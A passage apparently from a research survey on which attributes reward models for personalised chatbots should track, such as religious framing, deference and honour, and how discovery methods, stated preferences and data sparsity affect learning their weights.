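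Religious framing is one attribute outside the usual sets. Two answers to someone asking how to forgive a brother might give the same advice, but one begins "Forgiveness is something you owe yourself" and the other "Forgiveness is something you owe God". The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues found people on both sides of this choice, but reward models are more one-sided. Ghate and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of answers reflecting opposite positions on World Values Survey questions, then gave them to six models acting as reward models, with no information about the user. All six leaned towards answers that gave God little importance, yet the researchers classified 54% of the World Values Survey's roughly 94,000 respondents as being on the traditional side.

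Two answers can give the same advice but differ in whether they save the user's face. If a user has missed a deadline, "You misread the date, so ask for an extension today" blames the user, while "The date was easy to misread, so ask for an extension today" does not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three preference datasets, the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average than those they rejected. Ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so some of the effect may be a preference for correct answers. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses politeness theory to define "social sycophancy" as excessive protection of the user's face, including through indirectness. But readers will disagree about when such protection is excessive and when it is ordinary tact.

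Deference to elders differs from politeness, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a student and her father disagree about her career. Telling her "If you still disagree after talking it over, the decision is yours" is no ruder than telling her "If you still disagree after talking it over, the decision is his", but only the second defers to her father. The six models that Ghate and colleagues tested also favoured answers with less respect for authority, so the attribute affects scores. We can't infer from this which answer any particular group of people would choose.

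Changing one pronoun is enough to test for gender roles, as in "The engineer said she would check" and "The engineer said he would check". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) used pairs like this, along with pairs in which one text fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Leading reward models preferred the contradicting text for race and religion, but the stereotyped text for gender and profession. These tendencies can cancel out in an overall bias score, so a biased model can look neutral.

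Changing one word can make an answer culturally inappropriate. For example, it would be a mistake to advise someone to bring a Russian friend ten roses for her birthday instead of eleven, because Russians give even numbers of flowers at funerals. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test covering ten cultures in which a reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, and questions about values were the hardest. The researchers chose the right answers using reference material and had people check a sample, so CARB is closer to a test of knowledge than a record of what people prefer.

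The same meaning can be expressed in different dialects. For example, "She be home by six" in African American English means "She's usually home by six." Reward models tend to score text in African American English lower.

Indirect refusals are harder to isolate. PrefPalette's directness attribute would probably distinguish "I can't come on Friday" from "Friday may be difficult", though both can mean no. But it would not capture the conventions that determine whether a refusal is real. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests language models on taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which hosts may offer food several times because they take the first refusals as politeness. The wording of "No, thank you" is direct, but a guest who says it may still want the food.

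Honour matters when, say, someone asks for advice after a colleague mocks them in a meeting. One answer advises letting it go because replying would lose them respect, and the other advises replying because silence would. In experiments that Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues published in 1996, an insult from a stranger upset male students from the American South more than those from the North. The experiments tested reactions to insults, so it's only a guess that the same people would prefer different advice.

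The case for including whether advice is individual or collective as an attribute also rests mainly on research outside preference modelling, such as Hofstede's work on individualism. A suitable pair of responses to compare would be "Take the job if it's right for you" and "Take the job if it's right for your family."

### How a missing attribute can do harm

Leaving one of these attributes off a list doesn't automatically cause bad predictions. The argument that it does has four steps:

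1. The missing attribute affects people's choices.
2. In the training pairs, it tends to rise and fall with an attribute on the list.
3. The model therefore gives the listed attribute credit for the missing one's effect.
4. Later the two attributes stop moving together, and the model's predictions go wrong.

Suppose a group likes both politeness and deference to elders, with a weight of 1 on each, but only politeness is on the list. In the training pairs, each extra point of politeness comes with an average of 0.6 extra points of deference. In the linear approximation, the fitted weight is

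weight on politeness = 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6.

This works well as long as the pattern holds. But suppose that once the model is in use, the politest answers are the ones that encourage people to decide for themselves, so each extra point of politeness now comes with 0.6 points less deference. The right weight is then

1 + 1 × (−0.6) = 0.4,

while the model still applies 1.6. For an answer that leads by one point of politeness, it predicts that 83% of the group will choose it, when the true figure is about 60%.

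The model still picks the right answer in this case and is only overconfident. If the weight on deference were 2, the fitted weight would be 2.2 and the right one −0.2. The model would then predict 90% for an answer that only 45% of the group would choose. (With the Bradley-Terry formula, these fitted weights are exact only if deference always changes by exactly 0.6 per point. If it varies around that average, the fitted weight will usually be somewhat smaller.)

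The first step has to be shown separately for each attribute, and no one has shown it with preference data for honour or indirect refusal. There is good evidence that the second step can happen, since Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. The third step follows from the algebra if the model's only inputs are the listed attributes.

On the fourth step, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that correlations between quality and incidental features, such as length, may change when different people label the answers or a different system writes them. But it assumes that the effect of the real quality attributes stays the same. Even this is doubtful for cultural attributes, since Ana and Ben have opposite weights on appeals to faith. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) simulates a simple case of the fourth step, in which a designer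 plans a robot's route over dirt and grass but forgets that lava exists. Features that occur together on the safe terrain no longer do so on lava, and the robot's reward becomes misleading.

Training a language model on the scores could make the harm worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who wants more of every attribute when limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if a system optimises only some of the attributes and settles on a final state, it drives all the others to their lowest possible level. Under further conditions, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off.

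Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each. If the other two can't go below zero, the total falls to 14.1.

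The theorem needs the strong assumptions that everyone wants more of each attribute and that the score completely ignores the missing attributes. The first assumption is false for Ben, who doesn't want more appeals to faith.

### Models that read the whole text

That last assumption is the weak point of the argument. A model that reads the full text can learn to reward deference without a named attribute for it. PrefPalette's main component reads the full text, and it lost little accuracy without the 19 attributes. In the worked example, such a model could learn a weight of 1 on both attributes, and its predictions would still be right after the correlation reversed. So a missing attribute name may matter very little for accuracy if the training data are good enough.

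This defence works less well for ArmoRM. It also takes the whole text as input, but reduces it to 19 ratings before computing a score. Deference can affect the score only by changing one of those ratings, for example if raters found deferential answers more helpful. The weights can't correct for this because they depend only on the prompt.

Even a model without this bottleneck needs training pairs in which the two attributes come apart. Suppose deference always changes by exactly 0.6 for each point of politeness. Then many different pairs of weights fit the training data equally well, but give different results once the correlation reverses:

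| Weight on politeness | Weight on deference | Effect of one point of politeness in training | Effect in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

Nothing in the data favours the first row, however much text the model reads.

There is some evidence that real reward models learn the wrong cues. In a further experiment with CARB, Zhang and colleagues took answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and changed the central fact but kept the culture's name. They also made versions that removed the name, changed the language or reworded the sentences. The best reward models reacted most to the changed fact, while weaker ones reacted more to the superficial changes, even though their input included the whole answer.

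Leaving out an attribute also causes problems that accuracy doesn't measure. One is that the model's explanations can be misleading. If a community upvotes deferential comments and PrefPalette has no deference attribute, its profile of the community may explain the upvotes as a preference for politeness or conformity. A moderator who relied on that profile might encourage politeness and find that members didn't like the result.

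Auditing also becomes harder. Because ArmoRM has a verbosity rating, Wang and colleagues could correct each of the other ratings for it:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating.

They chose λ separately for each rating, so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's answers. The correlation could return on other kinds of text, but developers can check for it. To check for or remove a dependence on deference, they first need a definition and a measure of deference. General benchmarks are a poor substitute for measuring a specific attribute. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 24 models and found that those with higher scores on a standard reward-model benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but gender stereotypes somewhat less.

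The last problem is inefficient use of data. Once researchers have named an attribute, they can collect or write pairs that differ on it instead of waiting for enough to turn up by chance. They can also tell a model what to look for. When Ghate and colleagues gave models a user's full profile, with about 200 statements of values and four style preferences, the best models chose the right answer at most 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers had kept only conversations for which GPT-4.1 chose the right answer when given just the relevant information.

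The CARB paper provides a better comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to write out cultural criteria before judging two answers scored 78.8% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. An existing reward model of the same size, which reasons before judging but without structured criteria, went from 54.6% to 75.5% after retraining on the same data. Explicit criteria may therefore account for about 3 points, while relevant training data accounted for about 21.

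## Ways of choosing an attribute set

Researchers can take attributes from theories about values and manners, infer them from recorded choices, or ask people what they care about. They have tried all three methods on PRISM and got quite different lists.

### Starting from theory

Researchers can choose attributes from a theory before looking at the data, so the list can include attributes that rarely appear in the data. For example, Schwartz's values include tradition, even if hardly any answers in a dataset mention it. A fixed list also makes it easier to compare datasets.

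The drawback of using a theory is that it may be about something other than the preferences being studied. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded PRISM participants' instructions with a Schwartz-based list of values, which they chose over several other frameworks because it was the most comprehensive. They still had to add codes for whether a chatbot should seem human and whether it should seek a relationship with the user, and they broadened three existing codes to cover matters such as safety guardrails. No participant asked for 10 of the 51 values on the final list, including forgiveness and social recognition.

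### Discovering attributes in the data

Movva and colleagues call their discovery method WIMHF, after the title of their paper. It starts by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives

d = e(A) − e(B).

These numbers describe how the two answers differ, but nobody can read them. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks the difference down into simpler parts. Its encoder converts d into 32 feature values, z_1 to z_32, and sets most of them to zero, leaving an average of four per pair. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from what is left:

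d ≈ z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + z_32 v_32,

where each v is a learned direction. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible. Because only about four features are active at a time, each one has to stand for a difference that recurs across pairs, such as the use of emojis. The sign of z shows which answer has more of it. Movva and colleagues tried longer lists, but the extra features mostly repeated existing ones and barely improved predictions.

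The features don't have names yet, so GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different samples. A smaller language model then applies each description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the best description if the smaller model's judgments reliably correlate with the feature's values. Otherwise, they drop the feature.

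People's choices come in only at the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_k × z_k + γ × difference in length).

The coefficient β_k is the feature's weight in the pooled data, with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues tested how well the 32 features predict choices on five datasets. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability of choosing A to a random pair in which people chose A than to one in which they chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. Their improvement over guessing was on average 67% of the reward model's, ranging from 93% on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers.

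The short list explains only part of the gap. A regression on the answers' full embeddings averaged about 0.703, so roughly two thirds of the loss occurs before the autoencoder step. The embeddings may lack some of what people respond to, or a simple regression may fail to extract it. A longer list of features from the same embeddings wouldn't recover this loss in either case.

Movva and colleagues compared the features with 5,000 explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. At least one of the pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. This is decent evidence that the features mean something to people, although 40% of the explanations matched none of the active ones.

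The same attribute can have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Chatbot Arena, but PRISM's participants dislike it. In HH-RLHF, answers that go along with violent or illegal requests win 14 percentage points less often, whereas in Chatbot Arena, refusals win 31 points less often. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, and opposite weights may cancel out, as Ana's and Ben's do. So an attribute with no effect in a mixed dataset may still have a strong effect in each of its parts.

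### Written principles and unnamed directions

Other discovery methods produce different kinds of attribute. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles, such as "select the more polite output", that lets a language model reproduce people's choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by principles that people wrote beforehand. The method has five steps:

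1. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The researchers discard principles that don't help or that rarely apply, then rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

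Principles are easy to read and edit, but many different lists can fit the same choices. Findeis and colleagues derived principles for two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. They used 30 pairs of answers in which one group preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's, and 80 in which the other group rejected Llama-2-7b's. The principles for one group favoured concise answers, while those for the other often favoured detail, and neither list worked well for the other group.

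This is weaker evidence of a group difference than it looks, because the researchers selected the pairs by outcome. Mistral-7b won every pair in one set, and Llama-2-7b lost every pair in the other. A principle that described only Mistral-7b's style would fit the first set very well, whoever the participants were. There were also too few pairs to set some aside for testing.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, don't try to name anything. For each pair, they calculate z, the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. Mathematically, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is the average of z zᵀ once the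 mean of z has been set to zero. Each direction acts as a small reward model of its own. For a new user, the researchers keep the top 100 directions and give direction i the weight

k_i = exp(−loss_i) / (exp(−loss_1) + … + exp(−loss_100)),

where loss_i measures how badly that direction predicts a few of the user's choices.

The directions hardly depend on which answer won, even though z does. Swapping the winner and the loser turns z into −z and leaves z zᵀ unchanged, so choices can affect the directions only through the mean, or through the embeddings if these come from a model already trained on preferences. Like WIMHF's autoencoder, the analysis mostly identifies how answers differ and gives little information about which differences people care about.

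Luo and colleagues tested the method on five categories of preference, such as humour and scientific rigour, using five example choices for each. With embeddings from a small reward model, accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for a standard single score. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from fitting weights to examples. The principal components had a clearer advantage with a larger model. A single direction needn't correspond to a single attribute. Direction 9, for example, was the best or joint best for both humour and user-friendliness. The researchers did not inspect the directions by hand.

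### Rare attributes on short lists

A list of 32 features can include rare attributes. WIMHF found one feature for answers that give substantive information about abortion, active in 4% of PRISM's pairs, and another for answers that say nothing substantive about Israel and Palestine, active in 2%. PRISM's request for controversial conversations probably helped WIMHF find these features.

Whether a rare attribute gets a place depends largely on how much it changes the embedding. The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a feature's contribution to that is roughly

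share of pairs in which it occurs × (typical size of the difference)².

Suppose that 2% of pairs differ in whether they discuss abortion at all, with a typical size of 3. This difference contributes 0.02 × 3² = 0.18. A slight difference in formality, with a size of 1, might occur in 10% of pairs and contribute 0.10. A difference in deference to elders, also with a size of 1 but in only 2% of pairs, would contribute 0.02. Such a difference can be a single word, as when "the decision is yours" becomes "the decision is his", so deference could easily be left out in favor of an attribute that nobody cares about. The calculation doesn't include how strongly people feel about an attribute. Principal component analysis has the same problem because it ranks directions by much the same product.

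Inverse Constitutional AI excludes rare attributes more directly. By default, it drops any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, which in PRISM would rule out principles about abortion or about Israel and Palestine. Researchers can lower this threshold, but the ranking also favours principles that apply often. When Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on PRISM, a preference for overlong answers applied to 97% of pairs and was right in 58% of those, while a preference for numbered lists applied to only 18% and was right in 72% of those. Length therefore gets about 15 more correct votes than incorrect ones per 100 pairs, compared with 8 for lists, so it ranks higher even though it is less reliable when it applies.

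Researchers can use theory to decide what to put into the data. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues used WIMHF to find a feature for advice that "promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority". It was active in 20% of pairs, and its effect varied by country. The description is close to a blend of tradition, security and conformity, which are adjacent in Schwartz's circle of values. WIMHF could find the feature because the dataset's creators had made sure the answers differed in values.

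### Asking people

Open questions let people raise attributes that are missing from every theory and don't differ within any pair of answers. They can also show that people mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that among participants who asked for truthfulness, some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side's evidence so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they felt others were suppressing. A single truthfulness attribute would combine these conflicting preferences.

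People also attach conditions to their preferences, such as wanting a chatbot to be formal at work but not in a story, or to avoid harsh language unless the user requests it. They also disagree about whether they want more or less of an attribute. Of the 229 participants who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not.

The main doubt about asking people what they want is whether they then reward it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the priorities that PRISM's participants stated in the opening survey with their later ratings. The researchers computed 12 features for each of 29,347 answers. Seven were meant to match attributes from the survey, such as the use of cautious phrases to match safety, and the other five covered things the survey hadn't asked about. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt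 and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

Answer length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. The table shows some of the other features.

| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
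| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Phrases of caution | Yes, as safety | about 0 |

In Chen and colleagues' study, participants who said an attribute was important gave the matching text feature an average of only 0.09 rating points of extra weight, which is compatible with zero. When the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the extra weight rose to 0.93 points. People who cared about safety tended to favour models that others considered safe, but not answers with more warnings. Participants' stated priorities seem to be real, and the text features were poor measures of what they meant. However, averaging many people's opinions also removes noise, which could explain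 some of the increase.

The preference for longer answers is also more than a bias. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, and the answers were short, with a median of 57 words. In written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length, even in later conversations. Asking people directly about a concrete attribute may therefore be more useful than asking them to rank broad ones.

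None of this helped much with prediction. A pooled model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, which came from either participants' written feedback from other conversations or, less reliably, their ratings of each language model in other conversations. A better pooled model added 1.11 points. Individual weights on the text features didn't improve accuracy, probably because about six conversations per person were too few to estimate them well. When Chen and colleagues compared learning from people's ratings with using their stated priorities, the ratings were clearly better in only one of six comparisons. So in PRISM, observing people had little advantage over asking them, and asking also shows what they mean by an attribute.

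### Criteria for adding an attribute

A candidate attribute should improve predictions for people whose data played no part in choosing it. One way to test this is to choose the attributes without data from a particular group, then fit the model's weights to a few of that group's choices, once with the candidate and once without. The two versions are then compared on the group's remaining choices. This is fairer than testing a model fitted without any of the group's data, because the group's weights can't be estimated without some of its choices.

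Results need to be reported separately for each group. If an attribute raises accuracy by 10 points for a group that supplies 2% of the pairs and doesn't change it for anyone else, the overall gain is 0.2 points, which researchers could easily dismiss as noise. Movva and colleagues offer a useful preliminary check. They fit one regression with the same weight for everyone and another that lets the weight differ by group, then test whether the second fits better. In Community Alignment, the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections differed by political views and education. This shows that the groups differ, but not that the difference is large enough to improve predictions much.

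A new attribute should also add something to those already on the list. If the other attributes predict a share R² of its variation, the variance of its estimated weight grows by a factor of about

1 / (1 − R²).

If the other attributes predict an attribute with an R² of 0.9, researchers need about ten times as many pairs to estimate its weight as well as they could if the attributes were uncorrelated. Movva and colleagues put the top ten attributes from WIMHF and the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI into one regression for each of five datasets. Across the datasets, 34 of WIMHF's 50 attributes and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 still contributed reliably, so the two methods had evidently found partly different attributes.

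High correlation alone isn't a good reason to drop an attribute. In Chen and colleagues' data, participants' opinions of the 21 models on different attributes had an average correlation of 0.92, but after the researchers removed the effect of the models' general quality, what remained of each attribute still corresponded to people's stated priorities. Two attributes that always occur together in the training data may also occur separately later, as politeness and deference did in the earlier example. A safer test uses pairs written to differ in one attribute but not the other.

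Human labellers should be able to agree on which text has more of the attribute. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people who coded PRISM's instructions for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale reached 0.49, usually considered moderate.

Kappa can be misleading for rare attributes. Suppose two labellers each mark 3% of texts as religious and agree on 95% of all texts. They would agree on 94.2% by chance, so kappa is only 0.14. A sample with more religious texts would show more clearly whether they understand the attribute in the same way. The labellers also need to know the culture concerned. People unfamiliar with taarof might agree perfectly, but wrongly, that a guest's "No, thank you" is a refusal.

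The criteria for choosing an attribute should not require people to agree on whether it is good. Ana and Ben can agree that a text appeals to faith and still choose differently, and a preference model needs information about that difference.

Finally, an attribute is more useful if the weights people give it are stable over time. There is very little evidence on this. PRISM's participants stated their priorities only once, and estimates of a person's weights from two random halves of their conversations correlated at about 0.02. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that a correlation this low is normal with so little data, even if people's real weights are stable. They also cite a follow-up that brought back 530 participants two years later, but it tested whether training on a person's own choices improves a model, and found only a marginal benefit. If weights change but the attribute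 keeps its meaning, developers can keep the attribute and fit new weights.

### Who may decide

These criteria can show that an attribute matters to people, but not whether a chatbot should act on it. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on why designers ask for people's judgments. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, they provide information about facts or a community's views. In the authority model, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

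| Model | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | Coyne's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Probably a mistake | An excited or neutral tone |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Probably a mistake | The right dose of a medicine |
| Evidence about a community | A cross-section of it, or people who know it well | The community is divided | Offensive words in popular music |
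| Authority | A random, representative sample | The public is divided and needs a fair decision | Whether to take a stance on a disputed election |

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a model for each, which is much easier with a named attribute set. Religious framing, for example, needs more than one model. Whether an answer quotes the Quran accurately is a question of fact. Whether Muslims would find the quotation disrespectful is a question about a community, so removing the Muslim annotators who disagree with the majority would distort the answer. Whether a chatbot should offer religious advice to people who haven't asked for it is closer to a political question, and a representative body has a better claim to decide it than a company's staff or a panel of theologians.

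The models also limit how developers can describe their work. OpenAI's researchers said openly that they trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, to follow their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is consistent with the extension model. It would be inconsistent to ask a representative sample which attributes should count and then delete the ones the company dislikes. Coyne warns that developers who do this can appear to pass responsibility to the public while keeping control.

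Authority is the hardest model to satisfy. Most annotators are paid crowdworkers, and Reddit voters are self-selected, so neither group represents the public. Even a representative sample might vote down every attribute that matters only to a minority. Coyne accepts that minority groups may need extra weight in some cases, but the framework leaves open the moral question of how much.

### Whether every learnable attribute should count

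The best argument for learning a community's norms is that a model that doesn't learn them will still give weight to social attributes, probably according to outsiders' norms. The members of r/AskHistorians know better than a general pool of annotators what a good answer looks like there. For attributes such as offensiveness, a community's views largely determine the right answer.

But popular attributes are not always desirable. On Chatbot Arena, three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe, including a dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 pairs in which one answer most clearly refused an unsafe request and switched the labels so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time on a benchmark where guessing scores 25%. A model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2%, with no loss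 on the benchmark's other subjects. The correction was sensible, but like the extension model, it replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers'.

Which attributes are popular also depends on the setting. In Community Alignment, answers that mention environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. According to the researchers, sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, for example when someone asked what to wear to a formal event. A developer who treated the attribute's weight as a community norm could build a chatbot that avoids the subject even when people ask about it.

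A model that applies a group's average weight to its members risks stereotyping them. For example, a chatbot that quotes scripture to every Muslim user would be wrong about many of them. Demographic information may not help on average, either. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Findeis and colleagues warn that because many lists of principles can explain the same choices, someone could pick the one that makes a group look bad.

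Readable weights could also make manipulation easier. If developers know that a group responds well to validation, they can use it to make weak advice more persuasive to that group. Many people would object. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, the most common objection, raised by 18% of participants, was to a chatbot being biased or influencing users' opinions.

Echo chambers are a more speculative risk. If a reward model learns that a group prefers answers that share its politics, the chatbot may then write mostly such answers. Later pairs of answers would seldom differ in political slant, so members would have few chances to show that they welcome another view, and the model would keep its original weight on shared politics. Movva and colleagues mention ideological echo chambers but don't measure them.

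Their reply is to personalise only selected attributes. They start with weights β that apply to everyone and give each person a an adjustment δ_a:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + (β + δ_a) · z + γ × difference in length).

Developers fix the adjustment at zero for attributes they don't want to personalise. Community Alignment personalised only the preference for paragraphs over lists, the attribute on which people differed most. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. With 16 conversations per person, this adjustment improved AUC by up to 1.1%.

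Formatting is an easy case because hardly anyone worries that personalising it will create an echo chamber. Choosing not to personalise a social attribute isn't neutral, because it gives every user the population's average weight, which mostly reflects the majority's preferences. If developers personalise practical advice but not appeals to faith, for example, every user will get the same average weight on faith, however religious they are. Leaving an attribute out might be justified for partisan politics and wrong for religious mourning, and no predictive test can settle whether it is justified.

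An attribute that shouldn't affect the reward still belongs on the list, because a developer who wants a model to ignore it needs to be able to measure it. Movva and colleagues, for example, could correct the preference for unsafe answers only because they had a feature that identified it. The same applies to validation, partisan slant and gender stereotypes.

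## What makes an attribute sparse

An attribute is sparse when a preference dataset carries little information about how much weight people give it. This can happen even when the attribute is well defined, easy to label and important to people. Sparsity has four possible causes, and collecting more of the same data helps with some of them much more than others. The table uses appeals to faith as the example.

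| Cause | How it could happen | Does more of the same data help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attribute rarely comes up | Most prompts ask for recipes or travel tips | Yes, slowly |
| The compared answers don't differ on it | People ask about bereavement, but every answer is secular | Hardly |
| People's preferences are faint or inconsistent | Readers pick the religious answer 51% of the time | Only if there is a preference to find |
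| Few of the people asked care about it | One reader in twenty has a strong preference | Very slowly, if everyone's choices are pooled |

Fewer pairs of answers differ on an attribute when its topic is rare or the answers are nearly identical. The average weight a model can learn from the pairs that do differ is smaller when readers' preferences are weak or some readers have none.

### How many differing pairs a weight needs

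Suppose the two texts in a pair differ by an amount d on one attribute and are otherwise alike. If people's weight on the attribute is w, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the text with more of it a probability of p = σ(w × d) of winning. The loss for that pair, plotted against w, is a curve. The more sharply the total curve for all pairs bends around its lowest point, the more precisely the data determine w. Each pair adds a curvature (second derivative) of d² × p × (1 − p), and the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

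standard error of w ≈ 1 / √(sum over all pairs of d² × p × (1 − p)).

A pair with d = 0 adds nothing to the sum. If d is 1 and the choices are close to even, p × (1 − p) is about 1/4, so m differing pairs add up to m/4 and

standard error of w ≈ 2 / √m.

A common rule of thumb is to trust the direction of a weight only if the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. A weight of 0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%, meets this rule if its standard error is at most 0.1. That takes at least 400 pairs that differ on the attribute, which is 4% of a dataset of 10,000 pairs or 20% of one with 2,000.

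| Win rate of the text with more of the attribute | Weight | Differing pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 10,000 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2,500 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 100 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 20 |

These numbers are minimums. With 400 differing pairs and a true weight of 0.2, the estimate will fall short of the threshold about half the time by chance. Passing it 80% of the time requires nearly 800 pairs. If the texts differ by only half a unit, the required number of pairs quadruples. If other attributes make one text win 90% of the time, p × (1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the required number nearly triples. Correlation with other attributes raises it further, by the factor of 1 / (1 − R²) given earlier.

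### The other meaning of sparsity

Statisticians also use the word "sparsity" for an assumption about the weights: many attributes could matter, but only a few do. This kind of sparsity makes learning easier. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, worked out by how much. Suppose texts have d attributes (d is now a count), only k of them have a weight other than zero, and there are n pairs. Without the assumption, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n. With it, the error is proportional to

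k × log(d/k) / n.

If 10 attributes out of 1,000 matter, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 46. If we ignore constants, reaching the same accuracy then takes about a twentieth of the data.

Trying every possible set of k attributes would take far too long, so the usual shortcut is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss + β × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|).

Yao and colleagues study a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. They prove that it does almost as well as an exhaustive search, under a condition on how the attributes vary across the pairs. On real chatbot data, accuracy rose modestly, by about 1 point when they trained a whole reward model and by at least 3 points when they trained only its last layer.

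None of this helps with an attribute that is sparse in the sense used here. Yao and colleagues measure error as the average gap between predicted and true score differences over the compared pairs. An attribute that never differs within a pair has no effect on this measure, so an estimate can have very low error even when its weight on that attribute is completely wrong.

The penalty can also delete a real preference. Take an attribute that differs by one unit in a share f of the pairs and is unrelated to the others. The penalty sets its weight to zero whenever

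f × (win rate − 0.5) < β.

In the last-layer experiments, the penalty β was 0.5/√n, which is 0.005 for 10,000 pairs. For an attribute that differs in 4% of pairs and has a win rate of 55%, multiplying the share of pairs by the win rate's excess over 50% gives 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. This is below β, so a model trained with that penalty would ignore the attribute, even though 400 differing pairs are just enough to detect it.

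### Attributes that rarely come up

A rare attribute isn't sparse if the dataset is large enough. The abortion feature that Movva and colleagues found in PRISM is active in only 4% of the dataset's 27,172 pairs, but that is still about 1,090 pairs. Its effect is 11 percentage points, roughly the difference between winning 55.5% and 44.5% of the time. That corresponds to a weight of 0.22, which can be estimated from only about 330 pairs that differ on the feature.

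Many social attributes are rarer than this because they depend on the situation. An answer can save the user's face only if the user has something to be embarrassed about, and advice about honour is relevant only when there has been an insult. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,146 prompts and told it to avoid politics, human rights, and physical and mental health, among other topics. This is understandable for a public dataset, but attributes that matter mainly in conversations on these topics will seldom come up in responses to these prompts. The annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to raise things that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics.

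### Answers that don't differ

Even when an attribute is relevant to a question, the answers may all reflect it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues studied this by comparing the answers people choose with those language models write.

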